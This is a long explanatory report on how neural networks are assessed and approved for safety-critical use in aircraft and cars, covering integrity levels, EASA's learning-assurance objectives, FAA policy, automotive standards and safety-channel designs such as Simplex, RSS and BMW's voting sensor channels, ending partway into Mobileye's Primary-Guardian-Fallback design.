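# How industry makes neural networks safe to deploy, and which methods can spread across safety-critical sectors

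## Why can a neural network not be approved like other safety software?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of written instructions. Neural networks can do things that nobody has managed to program by hand, especially recognising objects in camera images, and manufacturers want to use them in cars, aircraft, trains, factory machines and medical devices. Some of these uses are safety-critical, which means that a failure can cause death, serious injury or major damage. Before a safety-critical function goes into service, the manufacturer usually has to show that it is safe enough, often to a regulator or an independent assessor. The accepted methods for showing this were developed for ordinary software and are poorly suited to neural networks.

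The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats risk as a combination of how often harm happens and how bad it is, and counts a system as safe once its risk falls below what society will tolerate. For commercial jets, the fatality risk in 2022 was only 0.11 per million flights, so someone who flew every day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

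### How industry grades a safety function

Each industry sorts its functions into integrity levels by how bad a failure would be. The level determines how rigorously the manufacturer has to work.

Aviation sets numerical limits on how often a failure may happen, depending on how severe its consequences are. Under the US aviation regulator's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (FAA, 2024), a failure that could kill or seriously injure a few people may happen at most about once in ten million flight hours. A catastrophic failure, which kills several people and usually destroys the aircraft, may happen at most about once in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour), and as a rule no single fault may be able to cause it. The software gets a design assurance level (DAL) from E (lowest) to A (highest). *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes a small network that identifies which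 lamp is connected to an aircraft's electronics. This function is DAL D in the cabin lighting, because the emergency lights still work if it fails, but DAL A in the emergency lights themselves.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from rough assumptions that British regulators made in the 1960s while working on Concorde. They assumed one severe accident per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of those accidents to the aircraft's systems, so they set a limit for system failures of one in ten million. To spare manufacturers from adding up every hazard, they then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA keeps the number because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. It also warns that meeting the number by calculation is not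 enough if experience suggests the failure can happen.

General industry uses safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4, from the standard IEC 61508 and standards derived from it. Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a guide from a German maker of machine safety equipment, gives the example of a machine that can break a limb or take off a finger. Workers come near it every day, an accident is very likely without protection, and nobody could get out of the way in time. An engineer scores exposure, likelihood and avoidance at 4, 5 and 5, adds them up to 14, and reads off SIL 3 for the function that guards against the accident. The hardware for that function must then fail dangerously less than once in ten million hours. For protective functions that rarely have to act, engineers count failures per demand instead. SIL 3 then means failing on fewer than one demand in a thousand, according to the slides *SIL Calculations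 and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024).

Cars have automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), from A up to D. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) mentions the hazard of following another vehicle too closely. Engineers assign that hazard an ASIL, and every safety requirement they derive from it inherits the level. For software, the ASIL determines how strongly the car standard, ISO 26262, recommends each of its listed methods, but it does not set a failure rate. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) shows that a design that can degrade gracefully after an error is highly recommended from ASIL C upwards, while independent parallel redundancy is highly recommended only at ASIL D.

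### How conventional software earns approval

Hardware breaks at random, and engineers can estimate how often, but a software fault is a mistake that has been in the program since somebody wrote it. Nor can anybody run the program and wait for it to fail, because a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means one dangerous failure in about 114,000 years, as Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues calculate in *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*. The FAA accepts exhaustive testing for simple systems, but the number of possible states makes it impossible or impractical for complex ones. Manufacturers therefore show that they developed the software with a discipline that matches the danger. This relies on what Salay and Czarnecki call the safety assurance principle, which holds that enough rigour in development brings the remaining risk down to an acceptable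 level.

Engineers typically start by listing the hazards and writing a safety goal for each one, such as keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. They refine each goal into requirements for the whole system and then for the software, until the requirements are exact enough to program. One might be to apply the brakes if the measured gap falls below a set distance at a given speed. Programmers write the code, and records link each requirement to its code and each piece of code to a requirement. Reviewers read the code. Testers derive tests from the requirements, and a tool records which lines and branches the tests run. If no test runs a line, either a test is missing or the program contains code that no requirement calls for. The manufacturer puts all this into a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

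Each step depends on the one before it. The tests are meaningful because the requirements are complete, and code coverage is a useful measure because the code determines how the software behaves.

### What training produces

A neural network consists of layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own set of weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The first layer takes in the pixel values of an image, and the last layer gives a score for each possible label, such as "pedestrian". A large vision network has millions or billions of weights, which usually start as random numbers.

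Training gives the weights useful values. Developers collect images that people have labeled with the right answers. A training program runs the images through the network and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. It then shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats the process many times. The loss rarely reaches zero, as the National Academies committee points out, and even a perfect score on the training images would not guarantee correct answers on new ones. Statisticians can prove bounds on the error, but the proofs rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice.

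Developers can then freeze the model, which means that its weights do not change after approval. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues note that a network can give the same output every time for the same input. A frozen image detector normally does, so developers can repeat tests on it. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a paper on what AI regulation can take from aviation, attributes part of the difficulty to output that is "non-deterministic by design". This describes some AI systems, but it does not usually explain why a frozen image detector is hard to approve.

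### Where the procedure breaks

A car that brakes for pedestrians may use a neural network to find them in camera images. The top-level requirement, to detect pedestrians in the car's path, is easy to write, but engineers then have to refine it into a specification exact enough to build from and check against. Salay and colleagues ask what that specification would be for recognising a pedestrian. People crouch, push prams, carry umbrellas and stand half hidden behind parked vans. Some rules help. For example, pedestrians are less than nine feet tall, so the software can reject any taller detection. But no list of such rules picks out all pedestrians and nothing else, which is much of the reason for training a network.

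The set of training examples takes the place of the specification. For safety purposes it is a poor substitute, because a collection of photographs covers only the situations it shows and, one hopes, similar ones, whereas a written rule can cover endlessly many. Dangerous situations are rare, so the collection probably contains few of them. Checking the network against its own training images proves little, since training has already fitted it to them.

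Neural networks also cannot be traced to requirements part by part. An auditor can ask which requirement a line of braking code serves, but nobody can answer that question about one weight among ten million. Retraining the network on a slightly different set of images can change its internal structure arbitrarily, even where its behaviour stays much the same, so part of the earlier safety assessment may no longer apply. Reviewers also cannot spot bad logic by reading the network, as they can with a program, because a table of weights has no logic that a person can follow.

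Code coverage can still be measured for a neural network, but the measurement is worthless. The code that runs a network is a short, general routine for multiplying and adding, and it is the same whether the network detects pedestrians or cats. One photograph of an empty street is enough to run practically all of it, so the tool would report full coverage even if no test image contained a pedestrian.

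Salay and Czarnecki estimated what share of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 remains usable for neural networks, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of each kind is unusable. With a specification but a model that nobody can interpret, three quarters of the verification methods are unusable, while 97% of the testing methods still apply. These fractions are rough because they rest on Salay and Czarnecki's own judgement of which methods still apply. The pattern makes sense, though, because a tester can feed images to a network and check the answers without looking inside.

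Testing, however, reveals many errors. The National Academies committee compares the 97.0% accuracy of a leading image classifier on a standard benchmark with the error rate of 10⁻⁹ that it calls a common baseline for safety-critical systems, and concludes that existing machine-learning methods cannot close the gap alone. The comparison is loose because the classifier dates from 2019, the benchmark counts errors per image while safety engineers mostly count dangerous failures per hour, and many wrong answers would harm nobody. But at ten images a second, an error rate of 3% produces about a thousand wrong answers an hour. Newer models and more favourable assumptions can shrink the gap by several orders of magnitude and still leave a large one.

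### Stated conditions, strange inputs and somewhere safe to go

Developers can make the problem smaller by limiting the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as weather, speed and place. The National Academies committee gives the example of a driving system only for motorways in daylight and good weather. Developers then need evidence only for those conditions, provided the car can detect when it has left them. A satellite position shows whether it is on a motorway, but detecting fog may require another camera and another neural network, which will also make mistakes.

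A network can meet unfamiliar inputs even inside its domain. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those the network was trained on, such as a person in a carnival costume on a clear afternoon. "Unlike" is hard to define because almost every photograph is far from every other when compared pixel by pixel. Developers may also be wrong about which features matter to the network. One classifier that separated bears from dogs turned out to depend on snow in the background, so a bear on grass could be a very unusual input for it, even though a person would see an ordinary test case.

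If something on board detects a problem, the system's response depends on whether it has a safe state, a condition it can move to and stay in without danger. A factory robot can often reach one by stopping. A car can stop too, but stopping in the fast lane is dangerous, so developers plan a minimal-risk manoeuvre, the action that takes the vehicle to its safe state after a failure. An airliner at cruising height has no safe state because it has to keep flying until it lands. The FAA normally classes any failure that prevents "continued safe flight and landing" as catastrophic.

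### Two ways to get a network approved

*Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications* (Adler, Akram and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two basic strategies. A manufacturer can take the network out of the safety-critical path by putting something trusted around it, or gather enough evidence about the network to let it perform the safety function itself.

The trusted part is usually a safety channel, an independent and mostly conventional piece of software that can overrule the network or replace its output. This follows the advice in *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook, to treat a learned model as an unreliable component and build a safe system anyway. For the pedestrian detector, the channel might be a program that brakes for any solid object that radar or a laser scanner finds in the car's path. Engineers cannot specify a pedestrian, but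 they can specify an object of a certain size at a certain distance, so the old procedure works for the channel. The drawback is that the car sometimes brakes for an empty cardboard box. Adler and colleagues see the main difficulty as designing the channel so that it reduces the system's performance as little as possible.

How often a safety channel has to step in for the network also matters. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, sets the boundary between the two SIL scales at one demand a year. A channel that steps in more often than that must meet the hourly failure rate instead of the less strict per-demand figures.

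Some functions cannot have such a channel, because no conventional program can do the job or judge whether the network has done it properly. The evidence then has to come from the network. European aviation regulators use the term "learning assurance" for planned evidence about the data, the training and the trained model, which replaces tracing code to requirements. Adler and colleagues found 54 candidate methods in 43 papers but did not test how well each one works. The National Academies committee wants components whose accuracy has been verified across their whole operational domain, and it lists this as something researchers still have to achieve.

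A manufacturer can also combine the strategies, and may have to. According to a literature review cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), no single method is sufficient at every level of criticality. Proving properties of a network mathematically, monitoring it in use and restricting the design around it each meet only some of a certifier's objectives.

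## What does a regulator ask of a neural network in an aircraft or a car?

*Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), sets out in detail what learning assurance should involve. The paper, whose second issue came out in March 2024, consists largely of numbered objectives for companies applying for approval. It is not law, but EASA can already refer to it in individual certification projects.

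The company has to show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected the errors in its learning process, that the trained model performs as required, and that the model can handle unseen inputs. EASA does not prescribe the tools for showing this. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes how to meet the objectives as an open question.

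Suppose a company wants approval for a network that finds the runway in camera images and shows the pilot where to steer. EASA and the company Daedalean have tried out EASA's objectives on a similar landing aid.

### Requirements and operating conditions

Engineers usually draw the conventional procedure as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. EASA puts two Vs side by side to make a W. The first covers collecting data, training the model and checking it. The second covers converting the trained model into a program for the aircraft's computer and checking again. The conventional parts of the landing aid go through an ordinary V at the same time.

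The company begins with a plan for the whole process (objective DA-01) and then writes requirements for the part of the system that contains the network (DA-02). These include how accurate and reliable that part must be, and how it will detect out-of-distribution inputs. They can be ordinary requirements, such as a maximum error in the runway's position at a given distance. The company doesn't have to specify what a runway looks like, but it has to deal with that difficulty through the description of the operating conditions and the data.

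Under DA-03 the company lists the parameters of the operational design domain and their ranges. Werner and colleagues point out that EASA and the car industry use this term differently. Carmakers use it for the conditions in which the whole system works, which EASA calls the operational domain. EASA uses "operational design domain" for the conditions that apply to the part with the network. For the landing aid these would include the brightness and contrast of the image and the blur from a vibrating camera. The ranges may be narrower than those for the whole system. Occasionally they are wider, because training a little beyond a limit can improve performance inside it.

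Some ranges depend on each other. For example, landing speed depends on weather and visibility. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, consider some of these links almost impossible to define in advance and propose deriving the domain from recorded data. Their program surrounds each recorded condition with a bell-shaped zone, whose value αᵢ is 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 further out. For any new condition, it combines the values from all the zones into one score, α = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ), and counts the condition as inside the domain if the score reaches a threshold. If a condition known to be outside the domain gets too high a score, the program shrinks the zone that contributes most and repeats this until the score is low enough.

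EASA wants companies to use the domain to find gaps in their data, but a domain defined from the data excludes any conditions the data doesn't cover. The company therefore gets a smaller domain instead of a warning that data is missing. This is acceptable only if the aircraft detects when it leaves that domain.

The company also has to write requirements for the data (DA-04), including where it comes from, how people label it and how strictly the test data must be kept apart. Experts then review all of these requirements (DA-07).

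### Collecting and checking the data

The company collects images that match the domain (DM-01), labels them (DM-02) and divides them into three sets (DM-06). Developers use the training set to adjust the weights, the validation set to choose between candidate models, and the test set for the final check. In safety-related applications, the test set must not share any data points with the other two. It should ideally be real data, with synthetic data added where real data is hard to get, such as at the limits of what the aircraft can do. EASA makes an exception for surrogate models, which are small networks trained to reproduce a known table or physics calculation with fewer computing resources, because the original calculation can supply the test data.

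DM-07 requires the company to check the data, above all for completeness and representativeness. One way to check completeness is to divide each parameter into ranges, which turns the domain into a grid of boxes, and count the images in each box. This soon becomes unmanageable, because eight parameters with five ranges each make 390,625 boxes, many of which will be empty. EASA requires less of the evaluation at the end of the process, which it expects to cover all pairs of parameters (LM-16). For the same eight parameters, that means 700 combinations of two ranges, which is feasible, but the evaluation could miss a failure that occurs only when low sun, a wet runway and a dirty lens coincide.

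Representativeness means that conditions appear in the data in the right proportions. Standard statistical tests can check this for altitude or time of day, but they are not enough for the images themselves, because nobody can list every background that might appear behind a runway. MLEAP, a European research project on approving machine learning, found that experts have to judge completeness case by case, using several methods, so a large part of the argument still depends on a reviewer's opinion.

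The company must also be able to trace every data set back to its source and repeat each operation it performed on the data. This serves some of the same purposes as traceability in conventional software, since an auditor can ask where an image came from and why it is in the training set.

### Training and testing the model

Before training starts, the company describes the network's architecture (LM-01) and records its other choices, including the loss function, how it sets the starting weights and the performance it expects on each of the three data sets (LM-02). The company also has to confirm that the system cannot keep learning in service, so EASA accepts only frozen models. LM-04 calls for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit how much worse the network may perform in operation than in development. For large networks, the known formulas often give limits too loose to be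 useful.

After training, the company keeps the training curves and the validation results (LM-05) and shows that it can reproduce the process (LM-07). It then runs the model on the test set (LM-09) and passes the result to the engineers responsible for the safety assessment. Several objectives go beyond average accuracy:

- LM-11 is about the learning procedure. Developers might replace some training images, add labelling errors or start from different random weights, and see how much the resulting model changes.
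- LM-12 is about the finished model. Small disturbances such as sensor noise should not upset its output anywhere in the domain.
- LM-13 covers adverse conditions such as snow and fog, out-of-distribution inputs, and "adversarial" inputs that somebody has constructed to make the network fail.

If the model does badly on the test, the developers can correct the data or the training. But once they use the test results to improve the model, the test set may no longer be independent, and they may need a new one. For the landing aid, collecting a new test set could require many more flights with a camera.

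### Onto the aircraft's computer, and checking again

The company must then convert the trained model into a program that runs on certified hardware. It identifies every change this involves (IMP-04), shows that none has harmed the model's properties (IMP-06), and repeats the performance, stability and robustness checks on the converted version (IMP-08 to IMP-10). Existing rules for aviation software cover most of the programming, but EASA says graphics processors will need their own guidance. Finally, the company reviews the domain and the data sets to confirm that they were appropriate (DM-08), and verifies each requirement for the part that contains the network (DA-10).

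EASA expects that some companies will not be able to produce enough evidence about learning and explainability to meet every objective. They may then need an extra layer of protection, such as a monitor on the network's output with a conventional backup system (SRM-01 and SRM-02). This can make up for gaps in that evidence, but the company still has to do the full safety assessment. Once the system is in service, the company keeps collecting data and looking for signs that performance is getting worse.

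### How much evidence a system needs

How much of this applies depends on the integrity level (DAL in aviation) and on EASA's AI level, which reflects what the human still does.

| AI level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Supplies or analyses information | Decides and acts |
| 1B | Helps to choose a decision or action | Decides and acts |
| 2A | Carries out agreed tasks to help the user | Oversees and can override at any time |
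| 2B | Works with the user on a shared problem | Oversees and can override at any time |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Monitors remotely and can step in |
| 3B | Decides and acts alone | Nothing during the operation |

A landing aid that only outlines the runway on a screen would be Level 1A. If it steered while the pilot watched, it would be Level 2.

For each objective, EASA states the lowest AI level at which it applies. It also states at which integrity levels the company must meet the objective, must meet it with independent checking, or may decide whether to meet it. The two scales are largely independent, so a Level 1A system can be safety-critical. For example, a runway outline in the wrong place could mislead a pilot in fog even though the pilot makes every decision.

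EASA will not at first accept neural networks in components at DAL A or B, the two most safety-critical levels, because it has little operational experience with its own guidance and some methods for meeting the hardest objectives do not exist yet. Networks that learn from unlabelled data are allowed only in DAL D components. An applicant could therefore seek approval to use Luettig, Akhiat and Daw's lamp-identifying network in the cabin lighting (DAL D) but not in the emergency lights (DAL A).

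The company also cannot get under the ceiling by dividing the work between components. In conventional aircraft design, engineers can sometimes give a component a lower assurance level because an independent one backs it up. Until EASA has more experience, it does not allow this for parts that contain a neural network.

### The state of the rules

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, lists requirements for high-risk AI systems in Chapter III, Section 2. They cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They apply to aircraft only indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation law so that new aviation rules on AI have to take them into account. Neighbouring articles do the same for cars and trains. For medical devices and machinery, the Act as adopted in 2024 applied the requirements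 directly.

EASA is now turning its concept paper into such rules. The mandate for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 sets of regulations that may have to change, from airworthiness to ground handling. EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It contains general specifications for trustworthy AI and covers systems that assist people or work with them, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). The same article reports that the public could comment until March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments in September. EASA plans a second proposal that would apply the general rules to each area of aviation.

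Meanwhile, the guidance has moved ahead of the rules. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June, with comments due by 12 August. It adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules and knowledge). EASA does not present any of this as a finished model for others. In September it told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that they might gain more from shared questions and terms than from copying one set of rules.

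Companies also need an industry standard that describes an accepted way to meet the objectives. A joint committee of EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, and SAE International, a US engineering society, has worked on one since 2019. It will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of committee slides, gives June 2026 as the publication date and mentions about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. The standard has still not appeared. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's public listing, lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with the volume of worked examples due in June 2027.

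The draft covers only frozen models trained on labelled data, and only up to DAL C. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, reports that the committee has not agreed on guidance for DAL A or B, and that EASA worried that the standard might not be ready in time for its rulemaking.

### The American route

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started from individual products, and sets out its policy in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise the policy as using existing procedures wherever they work, starting with low-risk functions and learning from real projects. Like EASA, the FAA separates "learned" AI, which is frozen, from "learning" AI, which changes in service, and it will begin with learned AI. It also holds the system's designer and developer,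 "not the AI itself", responsible for meeting the requirements (quoted in Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*).

Where existing rules do not fit, the FAA and the company negotiate an issue paper, which records how a particular product can show compliance. Collins Aerospace did this for a small network that recommends a cruising height to the pilot and replaces a calculation that needs much more computing power. Collins deliberately chose a DAL D function, since the pilot can ignore the advice. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its domain, an account of the data and training, and test results. They then agreed on a method of compliance, and the network got no easier treatment for being only one component of a larger system. Bezzecchi and colleagues regard the project as proof that the existing process can work, but one of them works for Collins,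 and an advisory function at DAL D is an easy case.

If Europe and the US keep separate approaches, manufacturers may have to certify the same network twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues think the cost could keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether.

### What carmakers have to show

Car standards divide the problem by the cause of the harm. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. But a network can fail to detect a pedestrian against a low sun even when the camera, the computer and the code all work as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases, in which a function is not good enough for the situation. Engineers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. They improve the design to handle the known hazards, and use simulation and long test drives to find the unknown ones.

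ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both to AI. It covers safety requirements for a trained model, data sets, testing and monitoring in service, so much of it corresponds to EASA's W-shaped process. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster and with less agreement than a full standard.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, is for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It is built around the safety case. For the pedestrian detector, the main claim might be that the car hits pedestrians no more than a stated number of times per million kilometres on city streets in daylight. The company would support it with narrower claims, each backed by evidence, for example that the network detects nearly all pedestrians early enough, that a safety channel brakes for most of the others, and that the car detects when it gets dark. UL 4600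 lists many topics the case must address, but it does not prescribe a design or set a pass mark. An assessor independent of the developers checks whether the argument holds. Once the cars are on the road, the company tracks figures that would show a claim to be false, such as how often the network detects a pedestrian late. The ED-324 committee drew on UL 4600, among other sources, when it drafted the aviation standard.

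The biggest difference between cars and aircraft is who has to accept the safety evidence, and when. An aircraft manufacturer cannot put a new system into service until the aviation authority has accepted the evidence. In the US, a carmaker certifies that its own vehicles meet the federal safety standards. Federal law does not require it to follow ISO 26262 or UL 4600, but the federal regulator can investigate and order a recall afterwards. Some states, including California, require permits for driverless cars. Europe is closer to aviation, because an authority must approve each type of car before it goes on sale. For fully automated cars, the authority also examines how the manufacturer manages safety.

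Car standards also have no equivalent of EASA's ceiling. ISO 26262 lets engineers split a requirement at ASIL D between two independent components that each meet a lower level, which is the kind of reduction EASA rules out for networks. Driverless taxis already depend on neural networks to see pedestrians, while aviation regulators are still starting with networks that advise pilots.

### Does a good process make a safe network?

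The FAA objects that ED-324 concentrates on how a company develops a network and gives too little weight to how the finished network performs. A company could document every image it collected and still end up with a network that misses runways at dusk. The approach to conventional software has the same weakness in principle, because regulators infer safety from the rigour of development. But they have decades of service experience with conventional software to support that inference, and very little with neural networks.

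According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA would prefer requirements for six measurable characteristics of the trained model, with evidence that the deployed system meets them. The six are the model's precision, its behaviour inside and outside the domain, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and the completeness of the data used to develop it.

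The committee's slides from an August 2025 FAA meeting suggest an answer. SAE International and EUROCAE describe their approach as performance-based, with system-level requirements guiding performance and data quality. A model must meet its requirements to qualify for deployment. The ceiling at DAL C limits the damage if the process misses something.

The W-shaped process also includes a good deal of measurement, since LM-09, LM-12, LM-13 and IMP-08 all test the model itself. The measurements depend on the rest of the process, because a score of 99.9% on test images is informative only if the images resemble real approaches and the developers did not tune the network to them. To show that, the company needs records of how it collected and separated the data. The FAA's own list includes the completeness of the data, so the two sides are closer than the objection implies.

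EASA leaves it to the company to propose and justify acceptable levels of robustness and stability, because those levels depend on the use. That is reasonable for a first set of guidance, but a company could meet every objective with a threshold that is too low, and the regulator would have to recognise this without an agreed figure to compare it with.

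## Can an ordinary safety channel make an unproven network acceptable?

A company that cannot show that its neural network is good enough can put a safety channel around it. In the usual design, the network proposes an action, a simpler component checks the proposal, and a fallback takes over if the proposal fails the check. Engineers often call the network the doer and the simpler component the checker. The checker and the fallback make up the safety channel. If the design works, the safety channel and the switch that activates it have to meet the integrity level of the safety-critical function, but the network does not.

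### From Simplex to runtime assurance

The idea predates the current interest in neural networks. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed the Simplex architecture, which lets people try out new control software without having to trust it. In a standard demonstration, an experimental controller balances a pole on a moving cart while a simple, well-understood controller stands by to take over. The simple controller can keep the pole from falling only if it takes over before the pole has tilted too far or is falling too fast.

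Engineers can calculate those limits from the physics of the cart. They write the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of rotation, as a list of four numbers x, and find a matrix P such that the simple controller can always recover if xᵀPx ≤ 1. The switch transfers control to the simple controller before xᵀPx exceeds 1, and nobody has to know how the experimental controller works.

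Aviation engineers call this approach runtime assurance. The standards organisation ASTM International published a standard for it, F3269, in 2017. The standard originally covered drones, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems in general. The standard describes how a safety monitor and one or more recovery functions can keep a complex function within safe limits when the usual methods cannot certify it. For example, the monitor might check that a drone stays inside its permitted area, and the recovery function might land it.

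The US Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin flight-tested a system of this kind on F-16 fighters around 2010, with the human pilot as the untrusted component. A computer constantly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If the path would only just clear the ground, the computer takes control and flies that path. The system went into service in 2014 and has saved several pilots, including some who had passed out.

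The F-16 system uses only the map and the aircraft's own instruments. The problem is harder for a car, because the things it might hit move and are not on any map. TTTech Auto's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* describes a version for self-driving cars by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, with a primary driving system, a monitoring system, a fallback system and a decision system that chooses between their outputs.

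### One control cycle in a car

The checker in a car needs a rule for what counts as safe. A well-known one comes from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of minimum distances that they call responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS). For one car following another, the minimum gap is

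d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

The speed of the following car is v, and the speed of the car in front is w. The rule assumes the worst case, in which the car in front brakes as hard as it can, at B. The following car takes ρ seconds to respond, accelerates at a during that time, and then brakes at only b, the rate it can guarantee.

Suppose a car is driving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) behind another at 15. Its response time is half a second, and a, b and B are 2, 6 and 8 metres per second squared. The following car covers 10.25 metres while it responds and 36.75 while it brakes, a total of 47 metres. The car in front needs 14.1 metres to stop, so the gap must be at least 32.9 metres.

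The control system might go through these steps ten times a second:

1. The network proposes a path, in this case staying in the lane at 20 metres per second.
2. The checker measures the gap, which is 33.0 metres, and calculates where the path leads. In a tenth of a second the gap would shrink to 32.5 metres, which is too short.
3. The checker rejects the path while the gap is still just long enough.
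4. The fallback brakes until the network proposes a path that passes. If no such path comes, the fallback begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as pulling onto the hard shoulder or slowing to a stop in the lane with the hazard lights on.

### The condition that makes the argument valid

The check must trigger while the fallback can still succeed. On a wet road, the same car might brake at only 4 metres per second squared. It would then need 55.1 metres to stop instead of 36.75, and the minimum gap would grow to 51.3 metres. A checker that still used the dry-road figure would react about 18 metres too late, even though its software worked as specified.

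*The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) turns this condition into a quantity that a car can calculate as it drives. The "last safe intervention time" is the latest moment at which the car could switch from its planned path to an emergency manoeuvre and still keep the predicted risk below a set limit. In one simulation, the car had two complete driving channels. The preferred channel placed a pedestrian well away from the road, while the other placed the same person close to it and predicted a crossing. With 1.6 seconds left before the last safe moment, the system kept the preferred channel in control in case it corrected itself. A tenth of a second later, the time left reached the 1.5-second threshold and the system switched to the second channel. If no channel had offered a safe path, emergency braking would have started with 0.4 seconds left.

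Waiting like this avoids unnecessary interventions, but it uses time that the fallback may need. The fallback also has to reach a safe state, and Hanselaar and colleagues point out that a car stopped on a railway crossing is not in one. A fallback that can only brake therefore limits where the system may operate, however good the checker is.

The safe-distance rule also depends on a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Mobileye gives the example of a residential street with parked cars on both sides. A child could ride out from between them, so the safest possible car would crawl and block traffic. Mobileye wants regulators to set the rule's assumptions for each territory. It says a car that follows the rule will never cause an accident, but this holds only if the assumptions are true and the car has detected everything around it.

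### BMW's three sensor channels

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. It is a Level 3 system, so the driver may look away from the road but must take over when asked. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) explains BMW's safety methods using a simplified version of the architecture and illustrative numbers.

A "Comfort Channel" does the normal driving. Three other channels run alongside it, one each for radar, camera and lidar (a laser scanner). Each tracks nearby objects and requests emergency braking if the car is not keeping a safe distance from something in its lane. The car brakes if at least two of the three channels request it and the Comfort Channel has not responded well enough. A mistake in one of the three therefore can't prevent a necessary stop or cause an unnecessary one.

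The production car's design is slightly more complicated. Its Comfort Channel combines data from all the sensors and itself accounts for safety limits. If the car violates the limits calculated from two or more individual sensors, the system switches to a safe fallback path.

In the worked example for BMW's simplified design, avoiding a vehicle that partly blocks the lane is an ASIL B requirement, and each of the three sensor channels has to be developed to ASIL B instead of sharing the requirement with the others. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) describes a design that does something like splitting the requirement between channels. Its normal driving path needs only ordinary quality management, which ranks below the lowest ASIL, while a second path with simpler perception and planning meets ASIL D. BMW's design resembles this one in one respect,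 because its Comfort Channel carries no safety-critical load.

The reason is that ISO 26262 lets engineers lower the safety integrity level of redundant parts only if each part can meet the original requirement alone. No sensor channel can, because each occasionally misses an object. Werling and colleagues see this as a limitation of the standard. They argue that a lower level could be justified because the voting also stops a software fault in one channel from reaching the brakes.

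The three channels also use neural networks, which BMW trains on separate data sets. Only the distance checks, the voting and the final switch are simple enough for Werling and colleagues to assume they work as specified. Conventional methods suit these parts well. For the voter, engineers analyse the code automatically and run tests that cover every line and branch.

The perception networks need statistical evidence instead. In the example, a car encounters a partly blocked lane once every 50 hours of driving. To stay within its share of the permitted risk, the system may fail at most once in two million such encounters. A simulation of the first design predicted about 1.1 severe or fatal injuries per million hours from this situation alone, more than seven times the rate for human drivers in all situations.

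Most of the risk came from driving at higher speeds, where the channels detected the obstacle later and the car needed longer to stop. Much of the delay came from a filter that suppresses brief false detections, and removing it would have caused more false braking. Lowering the system's top speed would have made it available much less often. The engineers in the example noticed that the blocking vehicles came from congested neighbouring lanes, so they limited how much faster the car could drive than the traffic beside it. The checker stayed the same, but its warning now came early enough for the car to brake in time.

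### Mobileye's Primary, Guardian and Fallback

Voting works for a yes-or-no decision such as whether to brake, but not when three systems give three different answers about where the lane is. For such cases, Mobileye uses a design it calls Primary-Guardian-Fallback (PGF). The Primary and the Fallback each estimate where the lane is, and the Guardian checks only whether the Primary's estimate is valid. The car follows the Primary if it is, and the Fallback otherwise.

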